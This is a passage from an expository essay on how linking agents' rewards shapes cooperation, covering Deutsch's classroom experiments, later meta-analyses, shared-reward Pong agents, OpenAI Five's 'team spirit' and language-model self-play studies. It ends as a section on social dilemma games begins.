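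Better evidence for substitutability comes from experiments by Helen Block Lewis, which Deutsch describes. People tend to remember interrupted tasks better than finished ones. When Lewis's participants worked alone and she interrupted half their tasks, they recalled the interrupted tasks 1.75 times as often as the finished ones. If someone else then completed the interrupted tasks, the ratio fell to 1.20. If a cooperating partner completed them, it fell to 1. Having a partner finish a task seems to have released people from it about as fully as finishing it themselves.

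Several of Deutsch's other predictions had less support. Members of cooperative groups did not clearly specialise in different roles, such as coordinating the discussion or supplying information. They did not learn significantly more, either by their own account or by their marks on the first term paper. Their friendliness hardly extended beyond the sessions. They learned one another's surnames somewhat sooner, but did not spend more time together outside class. There were no striking changes over the five weeks, although Deutsch's later "crude law" might suggest that the differences between the two kinds of group would grow.

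One of the weaker results concerns whether students perceived how their goals were linked. When Deutsch asked them how competitive they had felt towards the other members of their group, the answers contradicted his prediction in two of the five pairs. He questioned some of the cooperative students, and several explained that by "competitive" they meant feeling obliged to do their share. A later question about the desire to excel others gave the expected difference. The same problem with wording is likely to arise when someone asks a language model how competitive it is.

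The measurements have weaknesses too. Deutsch could train only one observer for each instrument, so he had no proper figures for reliability. When he tried to check the coding of remarks with a second, less experienced observer, the first recorded more than twice as many. Deutsch argues that his significant results show that the measures were reliable enough, and random error does tend to hide differences. But biased observers could also have produced such results, and these observers were in the room when Deutsch read out the instructions. He did not tell them his hypotheses, and the students' answers largely agreed with their ratings. Still, the puzzle times and the judges' marks are stronger evidence than the ratings of friendliness.

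### The size of the effect in later studies

Many researchers have since compared cooperation and competition, usually in classrooms, and often with a third condition in which each person's result is independent of the others'. *The Impact of Cooperative, Competitive, and Individualistic Experiences on Minority Individuals' Educational and Career Success* (Johnson and Johnson, 1984) describes the typical design of the Johnsons' own experiments. They randomly assigned students to the conditions, gave them all the same materials, and had three teachers follow daily scripts. The teachers rotated weekly, so after three weeks each had taught every condition. This design avoids some of the problems of Deutsch's experiment, in which he was the instructor, the experimenter and one of the observers.

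In 1981 the Johnsons and three colleagues published a meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of 122 studies of achievement and productivity. According to a summary by Martin, an accounting professor, results were better under cooperation than under competition in 65 comparisons, worse in 8, and no different in 36. They were better under cooperation than under individual work in 108 comparisons, worse in 6, and no different in 42. The effect size was 0.78 standard deviations in both cases, which means that if scores follow a normal distribution, the average person in a cooperative group would do better than about 78% of the people in the other condition. Results under competition and individual work did not differ significantly.

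Deutsch's cooperative groups competed with one another, an arrangement the meta-analysis also covers. Cooperation combined with competition between groups had an advantage of 0.50 over individual work, compared with 0.78 for cooperation in general. Summaries of the paper disagree about whether cooperation works better without a rival group. Martin reports that it was about equally effective either way, while at least one other summary reports that it was more effective without a rival. Neither version suggests that groups need a rival to benefit from a shared goal.

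Later estimates for college students are smaller. *Effects of Cooperative, Competitive, and Individualistic Learning Structures on College Student Achievement* (Hilk, 2013) combined 231 studies of 37,422 students. Students who cooperated outscored those who competed by 0.42 standard deviations and those who worked alone by 0.36. This would put the average cooperative student ahead of about 66% of the students who competed and 64% of those who worked alone. The effects on relationships between students were about twice as large, at 0.88 and 0.71. That fits the theory fairly well, since liking and helping follow directly from the link between goals, while achievement also depends on the task and on ability.

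Hilk's comparison of achievement under cooperation and competition used only 27 of the studies, while the comparison with individual work used 185. Hilk also tested whether results varied between studies because of the complexity of the task, the quality of the study, or whether the researchers had scored groups or individuals. Only the choice to score groups or individuals made a significant difference, and only in the comparison with individual work. Deutsch's own results suggest that a group can produce a better answer without each member learning more.

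### Tasks that need cooperation

Deutsch's students had to produce one letter together, so they depended on one another even when they were graded against one another. Competition may do much less harm when people can work separately. In *Interdependence, Differential Rewarding, and Productivity* (1963), Miller and Hamblin found that rewarding group members according to their relative performance lowered the group's output when they depended on one another to complete the task, but not when they could work independently. Rosenbaum and colleagues (1980), in *Group Productivity and Process*, also found that the harm from competitive rewards depended on whether the task required people to work together.

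Wageman's *Interdependence and Group Effectiveness* (1995) studied 150 existing teams of technicians at a large American company. The teams received group rewards, individual rewards or a hybrid of the two, and their tasks ranged from individual work to group work. Teams did best when both the task and the reward were purely individual or purely collective. The hybrid teams performed poorly, worked together badly and were less satisfied. A hybrid reward resembles a sharing weight between 0 and 1, so these results suggest that a half-shared reward may not produce half the benefits of a fully shared one.

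Wageman also found that interdependence in the task mainly influenced how much people cooperated, while interdependence in the reward mainly influenced their effort. If that holds generally, someone who wants cooperation should first change who needs whom to finish the work, and only then adjust the reward.

Competition does not always reduce performance. Murayama and Elliot (2012), in *The competition–performance relation*, combined the existing studies and proposed that competition sets off two opposing processes. Murayama, Elliot and Jury (2021), in *Motivational dynamics underlying competition*, explain that people who try to do better than others tend to perform better, while those who try not to do worse tend to perform worse. These effects often cancel out, so competition can seem to have little or no effect on average.

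David and Roger Johnson and Cary Roseth criticised the 2012 analysis. Murayama and Elliot list the objections in their reply, *Further clarifying the competition–performance relation* (2012), including objections to how the analysis defined competition and to its choice of control group. The control group matters because competition could have a near-zero average effect compared with working alone and still be much worse than cooperation, which is what the 1981 meta-analysis found.

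### Shared rewards and individual effort

People often try less hard in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. A group can also lose output because its members get in each other's way. The textbook chapter *The Psychology of Groups* credits Latané, Williams and Harkins with a way to tell these two causes apart. In *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (1979), they compared real groups with people who only believed they were working in one.

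Students wearing blindfolds and headphones were asked to shout as loudly as they could. When they believed that five others were shouting with them, they made only 74% as much noise as they did alone. Nobody else was shouting, so poor coordination could not explain the loss.

In *Identifiability as a Deterrent to Social Loafing* (1981), Williams, Harkins and Latané later found that students shouted about as loudly in groups as they did alone when they believed the experimenters could measure each person's shouting separately. Deutsch's cooperative students had observers a few feet away recording who spoke, which may be one reason they showed no loss of interest despite their common grade.

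Researchers on cooperative learning have responded to this problem by combining a common goal with individual accountability, meaning that the group's success depends on what each member can do alone. In one widely used method, pupils study in teams but take a quiz separately, so a strong pupil can't take it for a weak one. The team earns points according to how much each member has improved on their own past scores.

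The education researcher Robert Slavin compared methods with and without this feature in *Research on Cooperative Learning and Achievement* (1996). Of 64 studies in which the group's reward depended on the sum of its members' individual learning, 50 found significant gains in achievement, and the median effect size was 0.32. When the reward depended on a single group product, or when there was no group reward, the median was 0.07. Slavin was comparing different studies, so other features of the teaching may account for part of the gap.

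A team reward gives a correlation of +1 whether it depends on one joint essay or on four separate quizzes, but only the essay lets one member's work replace another's. The most capable pupil can write the whole essay and the other three still get the mark. With the quizzes, a pupil who wants a higher team score has to study or help a teammate learn. The reward for studying is still diluted, since four extra points on one pupil's quiz raise the average of a team of four by only one point. But four extra points on a teammate's quiz raise the average by the same amount, so helping raises the team score more than studying does whenever an hour of explaining adds more to the teammate's score than an hour of study would add to one's own.

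## Two Pong players under nine reward settings

Deutsch compared only two grading rules, and his students had probably met both kinds long before they came to MIT. Software agents can start without any such experience, and an experimenter can link their rewards to many different degrees. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues at the University of Tartu in Estonia did this with the video game Pong in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015). They weren't testing Deutsch's theory, but they varied two players' rewards from completely opposed to completely shared in nine settings and recorded how the players behaved in each.

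### The game and the training

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down at one side of the screen and tries to hit a ball back across it. When one player misses, the other scores a point. The experimenters fixed the reward for missing at −1 and varied the reward for scoring, ρ, from +1 to −1. At ρ = +1 the game is ordinary Pong, where one player's gain is the other's loss. At ρ = −1 both players lose 1 whenever either one misses.

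A separate Deep Q-Network controlled each paddle. Google DeepMind had recently shown that this kind of program could learn many Atari games from only the screen images and the score. The network estimates how much reward will follow each available action, and the program usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The players could move up, move down, stand still or "fire", which puts the ball into play. Both saw the whole screen, but each received only its own reward, and they could not send each other messages.

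Each pair trained for 50 epochs of 250,000 time steps, or 12.5 million steps in total. At first the players chose every action at random. The share of random actions fell to 5% over the first million steps and stayed there. After each epoch the pair played ten test games with 1% random actions, and each game ran until one player had 21 points.

The experimenters recorded how many times the players hit the ball before someone scored, how many times the ball bounced off the top or bottom wall per hit, and how many time steps passed before the player who had just scored served the next ball.

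### The correlation between the players' rewards

On most time steps nobody scores and both players get 0. Let p be the fraction of steps on which someone does score, and assume that the two players score equally often. Half of those steps give the left player ρ and the right player −1, and the other half do the reverse. The average product of the two rewards is then −pρ, and the average square of either reward is p(1 + ρ²)/2. To turn these into the covariance and the variance, one subtracts the square of the average reward, p²(1 − ρ)²/4. Scoring is rare, so this term is tiny, and the correlation is approximately

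−2ρ / (1 + ρ²)

Even if someone scored on one step in a hundred, the exact correlation at ρ = 0 would be −0.005 instead of 0.

To reflect the players' common interest in how often the ball goes out, the correlation has to include the steps on which the ball stays in. Across the scoring steps alone, it would be −1 at every setting except ρ = −1, because whoever scores always gets a higher reward than the other player. At ρ = −1 the rewards on those steps never vary, so the correlation is undefined.

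When ρ is below 1, the two players together lose 1 − ρ in reward on every point. Each player still gets 1 + ρ more reward for scoring than for missing, but this individual incentive falls from 2 at ρ = +1 to 0.5 at ρ = −0.5 and zero at ρ = −1.

The next table shows the correlations beside the results Tampuu and colleagues reported after the last epoch. The ± figures give the spread around each average.

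| ρ | Reward correlation | Hits per rally | Wall bounces per hit | Steps before serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 7.15 ± 1.01 | 0.87 | 114 |
| +0.75 | −0.96 | 7.58 ± 0.71 | 0.83 | 129 |
| +0.5 | −0.80 | 6.93 ± 0.49 | 0.64 | 148 |
| +0.25 | −0.47 | 4.49 ± 0.43 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.31 ± 0.25 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | +0.47 | 5.21 ± 0.36 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | +0.80 | 6.20 ± 0.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
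| −0.75 | +0.96 | 409.50 ± 535.24 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | +1 | 654.66 ± 542.67 | 0.01 | 393 |

### An abrupt change near full sharing

As ρ fell from +1 to −0.5, the correlation rose from −1 to +0.80, while the average rally shrank from about seven hits to about four and then recovered to about six. At the next setting, the correlation rose only to +0.96, but the average rally became 66 times as long.

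Rally length exaggerates differences in reliability. If the chance of a miss is the same on every attempt to return the ball, players who average 6.2 hits per rally miss about 14% of the time, and players who average 409.5 miss about 0.24% of the time. This drop is still a very large improvement for one step in ρ.

The two longest rally averages have spreads about as large as the averages themselves, because the players sometimes kept the ball in play indefinitely and sometimes didn't. These averages therefore don't describe a typical rally. To keep the ball in play, the players moved to the top edge of the screen and hit it straight across. At the edge, a random action can push a paddle in only one direction, and the paddle then moves back on the next step. A pair either finds this different way of playing or doesn't, so the jump in rally length is not surprising.

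In the journal version, *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017) explain why settings just below zero might not lead the players to keep the ball in play. Doing so forever is the best strategy at any negative ρ. But if the players aren't skilled enough, the ball will soon go out anyway, and at ρ = −0.5 the player who scores loses half as much as the one who misses. Each may then do better by competing for the smaller penalty.

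Applying Deutsch's theory to agents assumes that the agent perceives the link, and this is the assumption that seems to fail here, because a pair that has never kept up a long rally has little experience of what one is worth. Deutsch's premise about effective actions may matter too, since there is little point in sending a partner an easy ball if the partner will probably miss it.

The size of the rewards might also explain some of the short rallies in the middle of the range in the 2015 results. The absolute values in the reward table add up to 4 at either end of the range but only 2 at ρ = 0, so the players in the middle had a weaker signal to learn from. For the journal version, Tampuu and colleagues rescaled the rewards to equal strength at every setting, and the abrupt rise appeared again at ρ = −0.75 (the text has 0.75, evidently a misprint).

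Rescaling rewards can change behaviour even in agents that don't learn from them. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, a 2026 paper, tested five commercial language models on a repeated prisoner's dilemma at ten payoff scales. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number substantially changed how much the models cooperated, even though it didn't change the strategic incentives.

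*How friendly is your AI?*, a popular article on Robohub by six of the Pong researchers, describes the move from competition to cooperation as smooth. That fits the wall bounces fairly well once ρ is at or below zero, since they fall at every setting, but it doesn't fit the rallies. A designer who tried only ρ = +1, 0 and −0.5 would have concluded that the reward made little difference to how long the ball stayed in play.

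### Long rallies between rivals

The fully competitive players averaged 7.15 hits per rally, while the pair whose rewards had a correlation of +0.80 averaged 6.20. Using rally length to measure cooperation would therefore rank these two pairs in the wrong order. The competitive players returned the ball because each miss reduced their reward by 1. They hardly hit it early in training, and their rallies grew longer as both became better at stopping the other from scoring.

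Wall bounces separate the same two pairs better, at 0.87 per hit for the rivals and 0.38 for the pair with mostly shared interests. Tampuu and colleagues suggest that steeply angled shots are a sign of aggressive play, and the cooperative players did learn to send the ball straight across. A flat shot is help in Deutsch's terms, because it makes the other player's next action more likely to succeed. But this measure is also unreliable in the middle of the range, where the pairs at ρ = +0.5 and ρ = −0.25 had almost the same number of wall bounces despite correlations of −0.80 and +0.47.

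The networks' estimates of future reward show the link more directly. In ordinary Pong, when the ball travelled towards a player, that player's estimate fell and its opponent's rose. In the fully cooperative game, both estimates fell as the ball sped up, because a fast ball was a danger to both players. This pattern resembles Deutsch's cathexis and suggests that the networks had learned the link at the two extremes, even if players under the reward settings in between had not learned to use it much.

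A similar problem affects tests of AI agents as partners for people. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) studied Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and serve soup. They counted how often one player's action made possible a later action by the other and the result contributed to the finished soup, as when one player puts an onion on the counter for the other to collect. High-scoring agents often did very little of this with their human partners, and a team's score did not reliably reflect how much its members relied on each other. In some kitchens one player can do the whole job, so a capable person can make up for an agent that ignores them.

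### Why the players stopped serving

During the test games, 1% of actions were chosen at random from four options, so a player that never chose to serve would still do so by accident about once in 400 steps. At every ρ of 0 or below, the average wait for a serve was between 393 and 592 steps, which means the players had learned not to serve.

With ρ at 0 or below, players had good reason not to serve, because a player could lose from a point but never gain. According to the Robohub article, the fully cooperative players quickly learned that the best way to avoid losing the ball was never to launch it, and they developed their long rallies when the experimenters made them serve.

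For two equal players, the expected reward from a point is (ρ − 1)/2, which is negative when ρ is below 1. Players with ρ between 0 and 1 still chose to serve at least some of the time, though they took longer to do so as ρ fell. Tampuu and colleagues point out that serving can still be worthwhile when the opponent is badly placed. The networks also tended to overestimate future reward, which may have made serving look better than it was.

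A designer could not have predicted any of this from the correlation, because it doesn't depend on the average reward. It would still be +1 if both players gained 1 for every ball that went out. The experimenters considered that rule but dropped it because they expected it to produce nothing interesting. Under it, the players would presumably learn to serve at once and miss on purpose.

A later game, Cooperative Pong, avoids the problem. According to *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), both players receive a small reward for every step the ball stays in bounds and a penalty (−10 by default) when it goes out. Their rewards again have a correlation of +1, but now they can gain by playing.

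### How far the results extend

Tampuu and colleagues acknowledge that their learning method gives biased estimates of future reward. Two equal rivals should expect about zero, but in most situations both networks predicted about +0.5. The researchers thought more accurate estimates might produce clear cooperation at higher values of ρ and earlier in training. If so, where the jump occurs depends partly on the algorithm, and a designer can't assume it will occur at −0.75 in another system.

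The researchers studied only two players in one game, and they could measure only what they could extract from the game's memory, so they couldn't measure the ball's speed. The ten test games at each setting seem to come from a single trained pair, so the spreads in the table don't show how much results would vary between pairs. The jump appears again in the journal version, which makes it less likely to be a fluke.

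The journal version also tested the competitive players against unfamiliar opponents. A network trained against another learner beat one trained against Pong's built-in opponent by an average of 21 points to 2. The experimenters did not report a similar test for the cooperative players. Such a test would have been informative because a player that has learned to wait at the top edge may be of little use to a partner that stays in the middle.

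### Later experiments across the range

Some later work has found a more gradual change. *Emergent Communication under Competition*, a 2021 paper, varied how far two agents' interests agreed in a game where one sends messages to the other. Communication was proportional to cooperation and could appear even when the agents were partly in competition.

*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, also used Deep Q-Networks and found that cooperation fell continuously as the payoffs became harsher and the agents explored more. But its figures are averages over 30 runs, and an average can fall smoothly even when the agents in each run either cooperate or don't. This result may therefore differ less from the jump in Pong than it appears to.

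Theory gives some reason to expect uneven changes. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games*, a 2017 paper, generated random two-player games with payoff correlations from −1 to +1. Positive correlations more often produced games in which learning could settle at any of several outcomes, while negative correlations more often produced games in which learning cycled or became chaotic. Changing the correlation can therefore change the kind of problem the learners face, as well as how closely their interests align.

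*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) applied the idea to language models. Two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, negotiated over how to divide books, hats and balls. Each received its own score plus λ times the other's, with λ set at −1, 0 or +1. After every 500 games, the researchers trained the model further on the conversations that scored above average.

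With λ = 0 the average reward rose from 0.4 to 5.8, and with λ = +1 it rose from 0.7 to 12.1. The highest possible averages were 7.5 and 15, so the models earned similar shares of what was available, 77% and 81%. As with the rallies in Pong, the higher scores partly reflected competence. Much of the improvement came from learning to follow the rules and submit matching proposals, which the untrained model managed in only 6.8% of games.

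The conversations differed more clearly, growing longer under the shared reward and shorter when each model kept its own score, as Deutsch would have predicted. With λ = −1, the models learned to reach agreements with copies of themselves but did no better against GPT-4. Three settings are too few to show whether behaviour changes gradually or suddenly between them.

In *Coopetition-Gym v1*, Pant and Yu (2026) trained 16 learning algorithms in 20 environments, with seven random seeds for each combination. They kept the underlying payoffs the same while switching the rewards between private, partly shared and fully shared. This design can separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the algorithm, which the Pong experiment could not do. It does not include opposed rewards, so it covers only part of the range tested in Pong.

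In an exploratory working paper, *The Axiom of Consent*, Farzulla (2026) directly varied the correlation between learners' targets. A cooperative correlation brought learners closer to the best possible reward when they competed over a shared state, but made no difference to independent learners with separate problems. Pong's players always share a ball, so the Pong experiment could not have shown that the effect depends on a shared state.

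## A Dota 2 team with shared rewards and an opposing team

Pong has only two players, so its designers had to set only one link between the players' rewards. The video game Dota 2 has two opposing teams of five, so a designer has to link each player's reward to those of four teammates and five opponents. OpenAI did this for OpenAI Five, a team of neural networks that it trained from June 2018 to April 2019 and then switched off. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) gives the full reward formula and the results of some tests of it.

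Each Dota 2 player controls a "hero", which grows stronger by collecting gold and experience. A team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although people abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. It could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

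### The rewards for each hero

A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each hero makes roughly 20,000 decisions before either team wins. If only the win were rewarded, a hero would learn very little about which decisions were good, so the researchers also rewarded things that human players regard as progress.

Some of these rewards went only to the hero concerned, such as 0.006 for each unit of gold, 0.002 for each point of experience and −1 for dying. Others went in full to all five heroes, who each received 5 when the team won, between 2.25 and 4.5 when it destroyed a tower, and −2 when it lost the courier that carries its items.

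Heroes earn far more late in a game than early, so the researchers reduced every reward except the one for winning by 40% for each ten minutes of play. After 45 minutes, a unit of gold counted for about a tenth as much as at the start.

The individual rewards gave heroes a reason to compete with their own teammates, for example over who finished off an enemy. According to the news report *OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team with inhuman precision*, the bots at first stole kills from each other.

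### Team spirit and the opponents' average

OpenAI applied the general sharing rule within each team and called the sharing weight τ "team spirit".

The researchers then subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward. OpenAI (2018) explains that they did this to stop the agents from finding positive-sum situations. Both teams earned rewards for gold, for example, so without the subtraction they might have done well by collecting gold and leaving each other alone.

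Suppose that the ten heroes' original rewards are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The earlier formula for partial sharing in a group gives the correlation between two teammates before the subtraction. After the subtraction, the correlation is (2 − s)/(2 + 4s) between teammates and −2/(2 + 4s) between opponents, where s = (1 − τ)².

| τ | Teammates, before subtraction | Teammates, after | Opponents, after | Variation in a hero's reward that comes from its own earnings |
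|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.17 | −0.33 | 83% |
| 0.3 | +0.17 | +0.38 | −0.51 | 73% |
| 0.5 | +0.38 | +0.58 | −0.67 | 60% |
| 0.8 | +0.83 | +0.91 | −0.93 | 30% |
| 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 10% |

Raising team spirit also makes opponents more opposed, even though its formula doesn't include them. After the subtraction, the ten rewards always add up to zero, so the average correlation over all 45 pairs of players is −1/9 at every τ, as in five-a-side robot soccer. Raising the correlation between teammates therefore lowers it between opponents. Deutsch's two grading rules also left the average link between students unchanged.

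The real correlations would have been somewhat different, because rewards given to the whole team raised the correlation between teammates' rewards even at τ = 0, while competition for the same gold lowered it.

Leaving aside rewards given to the whole team, a hero gained 0.2τ when a teammate gained a point and 0.2 when an opponent lost one, whatever the value of τ. At τ = 0.3, a hero therefore gained more than three times as much by making an opponent lose a point as by helping a teammate gain one. The two were equal only at τ = 1.

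### Raising team spirit during training

The researchers ultimately wanted τ = 1 because they cared only about the team's success. But they found that a lower τ gave heroes a clearer signal early in training, while the heroes were still learning to move and fight.

This is because, at τ = 1, only a tenth of the variation in a hero's reward comes from what that hero earned, and the rest comes from the other nine (last column of the table). In the first games the heroes wandered aimlessly around the map, so a hero that did something useful could easily receive a low reward because of its teammates' mistakes. Deutsch assumed that people's actions are more often effective than bungling, which was not yet true of these heroes.

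In the version that OpenAI described in June 2018, team spirit rose from 0 to 1 over training. In the main run, which began at the end of that month, it rose from 0.3 to 1. In 2019 the researchers trained a second team, Rerun, from scratch and began raising its team spirit from 0.3 to 0.8 after 13 days. They planned to go on to 1, but stopped because Rerun was already winning over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Full sharing was evidently not necessary to beat a team trained with it, though Rerun also had the advantage of using the final code from the start.

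Berner and colleagues ran one test that isolates the effect of team spirit, but it covered only early training. They measured how quickly teams with different team spirit settings reached given levels of TrueSkill, a rating on which random play scores 0 and the version that beat OG scores 254. Teams with a setting of 0 were fastest to reach levels below 125, and teams with a setting of 0.5 were fastest to reach 150 and 175. The researchers expected a setting of 1 to be best later, but they did not test this. They could not repeat every experiment, and they measured only how well the teams played, not how much the heroes helped each other.

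The researchers also trained a team on winning and losing alone, which gives a correlation of +1 between teammates and −1 between opponents from the first game. This team learned much more slowly than one with the detailed rewards, but it reached a rating of 155, well above the rating of about 105 for a program with hand-written rules. It played the start of the game badly but learned to coordinate fights later on. A fully shared reward therefore slowed learning without preventing it, though the comparison isn't exact because the researchers also made this team give more weight to distant rewards.

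Less sharing may not always give a clearer signal. Rerun got worse when its heroes began using the Divine Rapier, a powerful sword that drops when its owner dies and that anyone can then pick up. When the researchers banned the sword, Rerun kept improving. The original team did not have this problem, perhaps because its team spirit was already 1 when the researchers introduced the item. The researchers suspect that the sword made rewards more variable. If so, full sharing would have helped, because whenever one teammate lost what another gained, the two changes would have cancelled out.

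Outside OpenAI, *Megaverse* (2021) tested the same approach on teams of two and four simulated agents, raising team spirit from 0 to 1 over the first billion steps. Performance stayed the same or fell on every task except building a tower, where teams of both sizes improved. The researchers attributed the poor results to the difficulty of credit assignment.

Some recent language-model teams are trained without a stage of individual rewards. *s³* (2026) gives every message, action and piece of private reasoning the same credit, based on how well the whole team did compared with other teams on the same problem. *Avalon-M1* (2026) also trains every agent on one collective reward, citing earlier work on the video game StarCraft in which agents trained only on a team reward did as well as those trained with methods for estimating each agent's contribution. Language models probably need individual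 rewards less than OpenAI Five did, because they can already write and reason before team training begins, whereas OpenAI Five's networks started from random settings.

### Teamwork without liking or persuasion

OpenAI Five's heroes gave up resources for one another, as Deutsch would have predicted. The professional commentator Blitz said the team felt like "five selfless players". Early versions gave support heroes, which normally have low priority, unusually large amounts of gold and experience. They also repeatedly gave up the safer side of their own territory to take control of the enemy's. Later versions concentrated resources on the strongest heroes, as human teams often do.

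This is close to substitutability and follows from the reward formula. At τ = 1, a unit of gold adds 0.0012 to every hero's reward, whoever collects it, so each hero gains if the gold goes where it will most help the team win.

The heroes also divided some of the work. The researchers trained small networks to predict, from each hero's internal state, whether that hero would help destroy a particular building. In the first game against OG, the networks often predicted that all five heroes would take part. In a few cases they predicted that one or two would not, and the replay showed those heroes busy elsewhere on the map.

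There is no evidence that OpenAI Five's heroes liked each other or had any similar attitude. Deutsch's students had to persuade four other people to accept an idea before their group could use it, but the heroes had little need for persuasion because all five were copies of one policy with almost identical observations. They could not send each other messages, although the final design automatically pooled part of what they observed.

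Some of the apparent generosity came from hand-written rules rather than learning. The rules chose which heroes would buy items for the whole team, based on a prediction of who would end the game poorest, because poorer heroes do this job in human teams. The evidence for the rest comes mostly from people watching games, and the researchers acknowledge that the team's style is hard to analyse rigorously. Team spirit also rose as the heroes became more skilled, so the change from stealing kills to helping each other can't be attributed to sharing alone.

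The researchers came close to testing whether the heroes could adapt to a perceived link between their goals. They picked each game's team spirit at random from four values and let the heroes observe it, hoping to get both selfish and selfless games. They soon decided this wasn't helping and dropped it, and did not report how the heroes behaved at each value.

### Opposition as training for language models

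OpenAI Five learned through self-play, training against copies of itself. It played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, so that it could still beat earlier strategies. The opponent improved along with the team and so remained a challenge. Here, negative interdependence was a way to produce skill, whatever the designers wanted the agents to do afterwards.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to language models. One model plays both sides of three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a very small version of poker), and a simple negotiation over resources. At each turn it writes its reasoning, then makes a move. It receives a reward only at the end of the game, normally +1 for the winning side and −1 for the losing side.

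Because one network is both winner and loser, its average reward is always zero, so the training has to treat each side separately. Liu and colleagues keep a running average of the reward for each role in each game and subtract it from the reward that role receives. This matters in tic-tac-toe, where the player who moves first has an advantage, so a win by the second player should earn more credit. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning partway through training, and its score on mathematics fell from 35% to 12%.

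With the correction, training on the three games raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning. A larger version improved from 39.5% to 49.6%. Two models that already had more training gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. The games contained none of the test material. Training on poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4%, so the other two games added little to its average.

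The researchers had another language model, GPT-4.1, look for three habits of reasoning in game transcripts and mathematics solutions to find out what had transferred. Late in training, working through cases one by one appeared in 72% of the game transcripts and 71% of the solutions, looking for patterns in 35% and 45%, and calculating expected values in 78% and 28%. The last difference may simply reflect how few mathematics problems call for an expected value.

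An improving opponent seems important. A model that trained against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning none of its games to 62.5% of them, but its reasoning scores levelled off once it had found weaknesses to exploit. The self-play model kept winning about half its games against a slightly earlier version of itself, and its reasoning continued to improve.

That doesn't show that the players' rewards need to be opposed, because SPIRAL had no cooperative game for comparison. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) included one in *MARSHAL*. They trained separate copies of the model Qwen3-4B on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, a card game in which both players receive the same reward. They then tested each copy on seven sets of questions, alone and in two multi-agent systems. The agents debate and try to refute each other in MAD, and work together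 in AutoGen.

| Training | Alone | Debating | Working together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 72.5 | 79.1 |
| Tic-tac-toe (opposed rewards) | 63.5 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| Kuhn poker (opposed rewards) | 61.4 | 74.5 | 81.5 |
| Small Hanabi (shared reward) | 62.1 | 73.7 | 81.5 |
| All three games | 62.8 | 76.0 | 82.2 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive games prepare a model for debate and cooperative games prepare it for teamwork. The debate scores fit this, but poker and Hanabi did equally well in the cooperative system. When the models worked alone, Hanabi's score fell between those of the two competitive games. So a game with a shared reward can also improve reasoning, and the choice of game may matter as much as how the players' rewards are linked. The differences are also small. One of the seven tests has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer there raises a model's average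 by almost half a point.

Opposed rewards can also produce skills that work only against a copy of the same model. When Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to negotiate, the version with shared rewards improved from 4.6 to 11.6 points with human partners, and the version with separate rewards improved from 0.8 to 4.9. The version with directly opposed rewards often failed to reach agreement with people. SPIRAL's negotiation specialist did better, raising its win rate against another Gemini model from 15.6% to 39.1%. The training methods may explain the difference, since Liao and colleagues only had their model imitate its more successful conversations, while SPIRAL also penalised losing.

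The most recent work in this line, *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that self-play adds less when a model has already learned from a stronger one. The researchers used language models to write 26 new zero-sum games and added them to SPIRAL's three. Before self-play, they had Qwen3-4B-Base imitate a larger model's play, which raised its average on 13 reasoning tests from 45.5% to 62.5%. Self-play then raised it to 64.9%, so imitation accounted for almost nine-tenths of the total gain. On three other models, self-play added 0.3 to 2.8 points.

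Even that small gain depended on the algorithm. When Li and colleagues used SPIRAL's method of averaging rewards on the same games, self-play improved Qwen3-4B-Base by only 0.2 points. SPIRAL keeps a separate running average for each variant, and with hundreds of variants, the model played each one too rarely for those averages to be reliable. Li and colleagues' own method also uses results from similar games to estimate a player's expected score.

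## Partly shared rewards in social dilemma games

OpenAI Five's heroes had a rival team to beat, but a group in a social dilemma can do badly without any rival, because each member gains by leaving the work to the others. Sharing rewards should remove that incentive. In the prisoner's dilemma worked through earlier, removing it took a sharing weight τ of 0.8. Agents that learn a game by trial and error may need a different amount of sharing, and too much may make the game harder to learn.

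### A river and an orchard

Researchers have mostly studied this question in simple video games played on a grid. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes one of the best known, Cleanup. Each of five agents earns a point for every apple it picks in an orchard. As waste builds up in a river elsewhere on the map, the apples grow more slowly, and once it covers 40% of the river, they stop growing. An agent can go to the river and clear waste, but it earns nothing for this and can't pick apples while it is there. Each agent therefore does best by picking while others clean, but if nobody cleans, nobody earns anything. An agent can also give up 1 point to fine another agent 50.

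In Harvest, a second game, players need to show restraint instead of doing work. Apples regrow faster when other apples are nearby, and an area picked bare never recovers. A player who takes the last apple in an area gets a point immediately, but the whole group loses the apples that would have grown there. In Gathering, an earlier two-player game, each player can collect apples or use a beam to remove the other from play temporarily.

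Even before agents share rewards in Cleanup, the pickers depend on the cleaners but do nothing for them in return. Sharing rewards gives the cleaners a stake in the apples the pickers collect.

### The most an agent can keep

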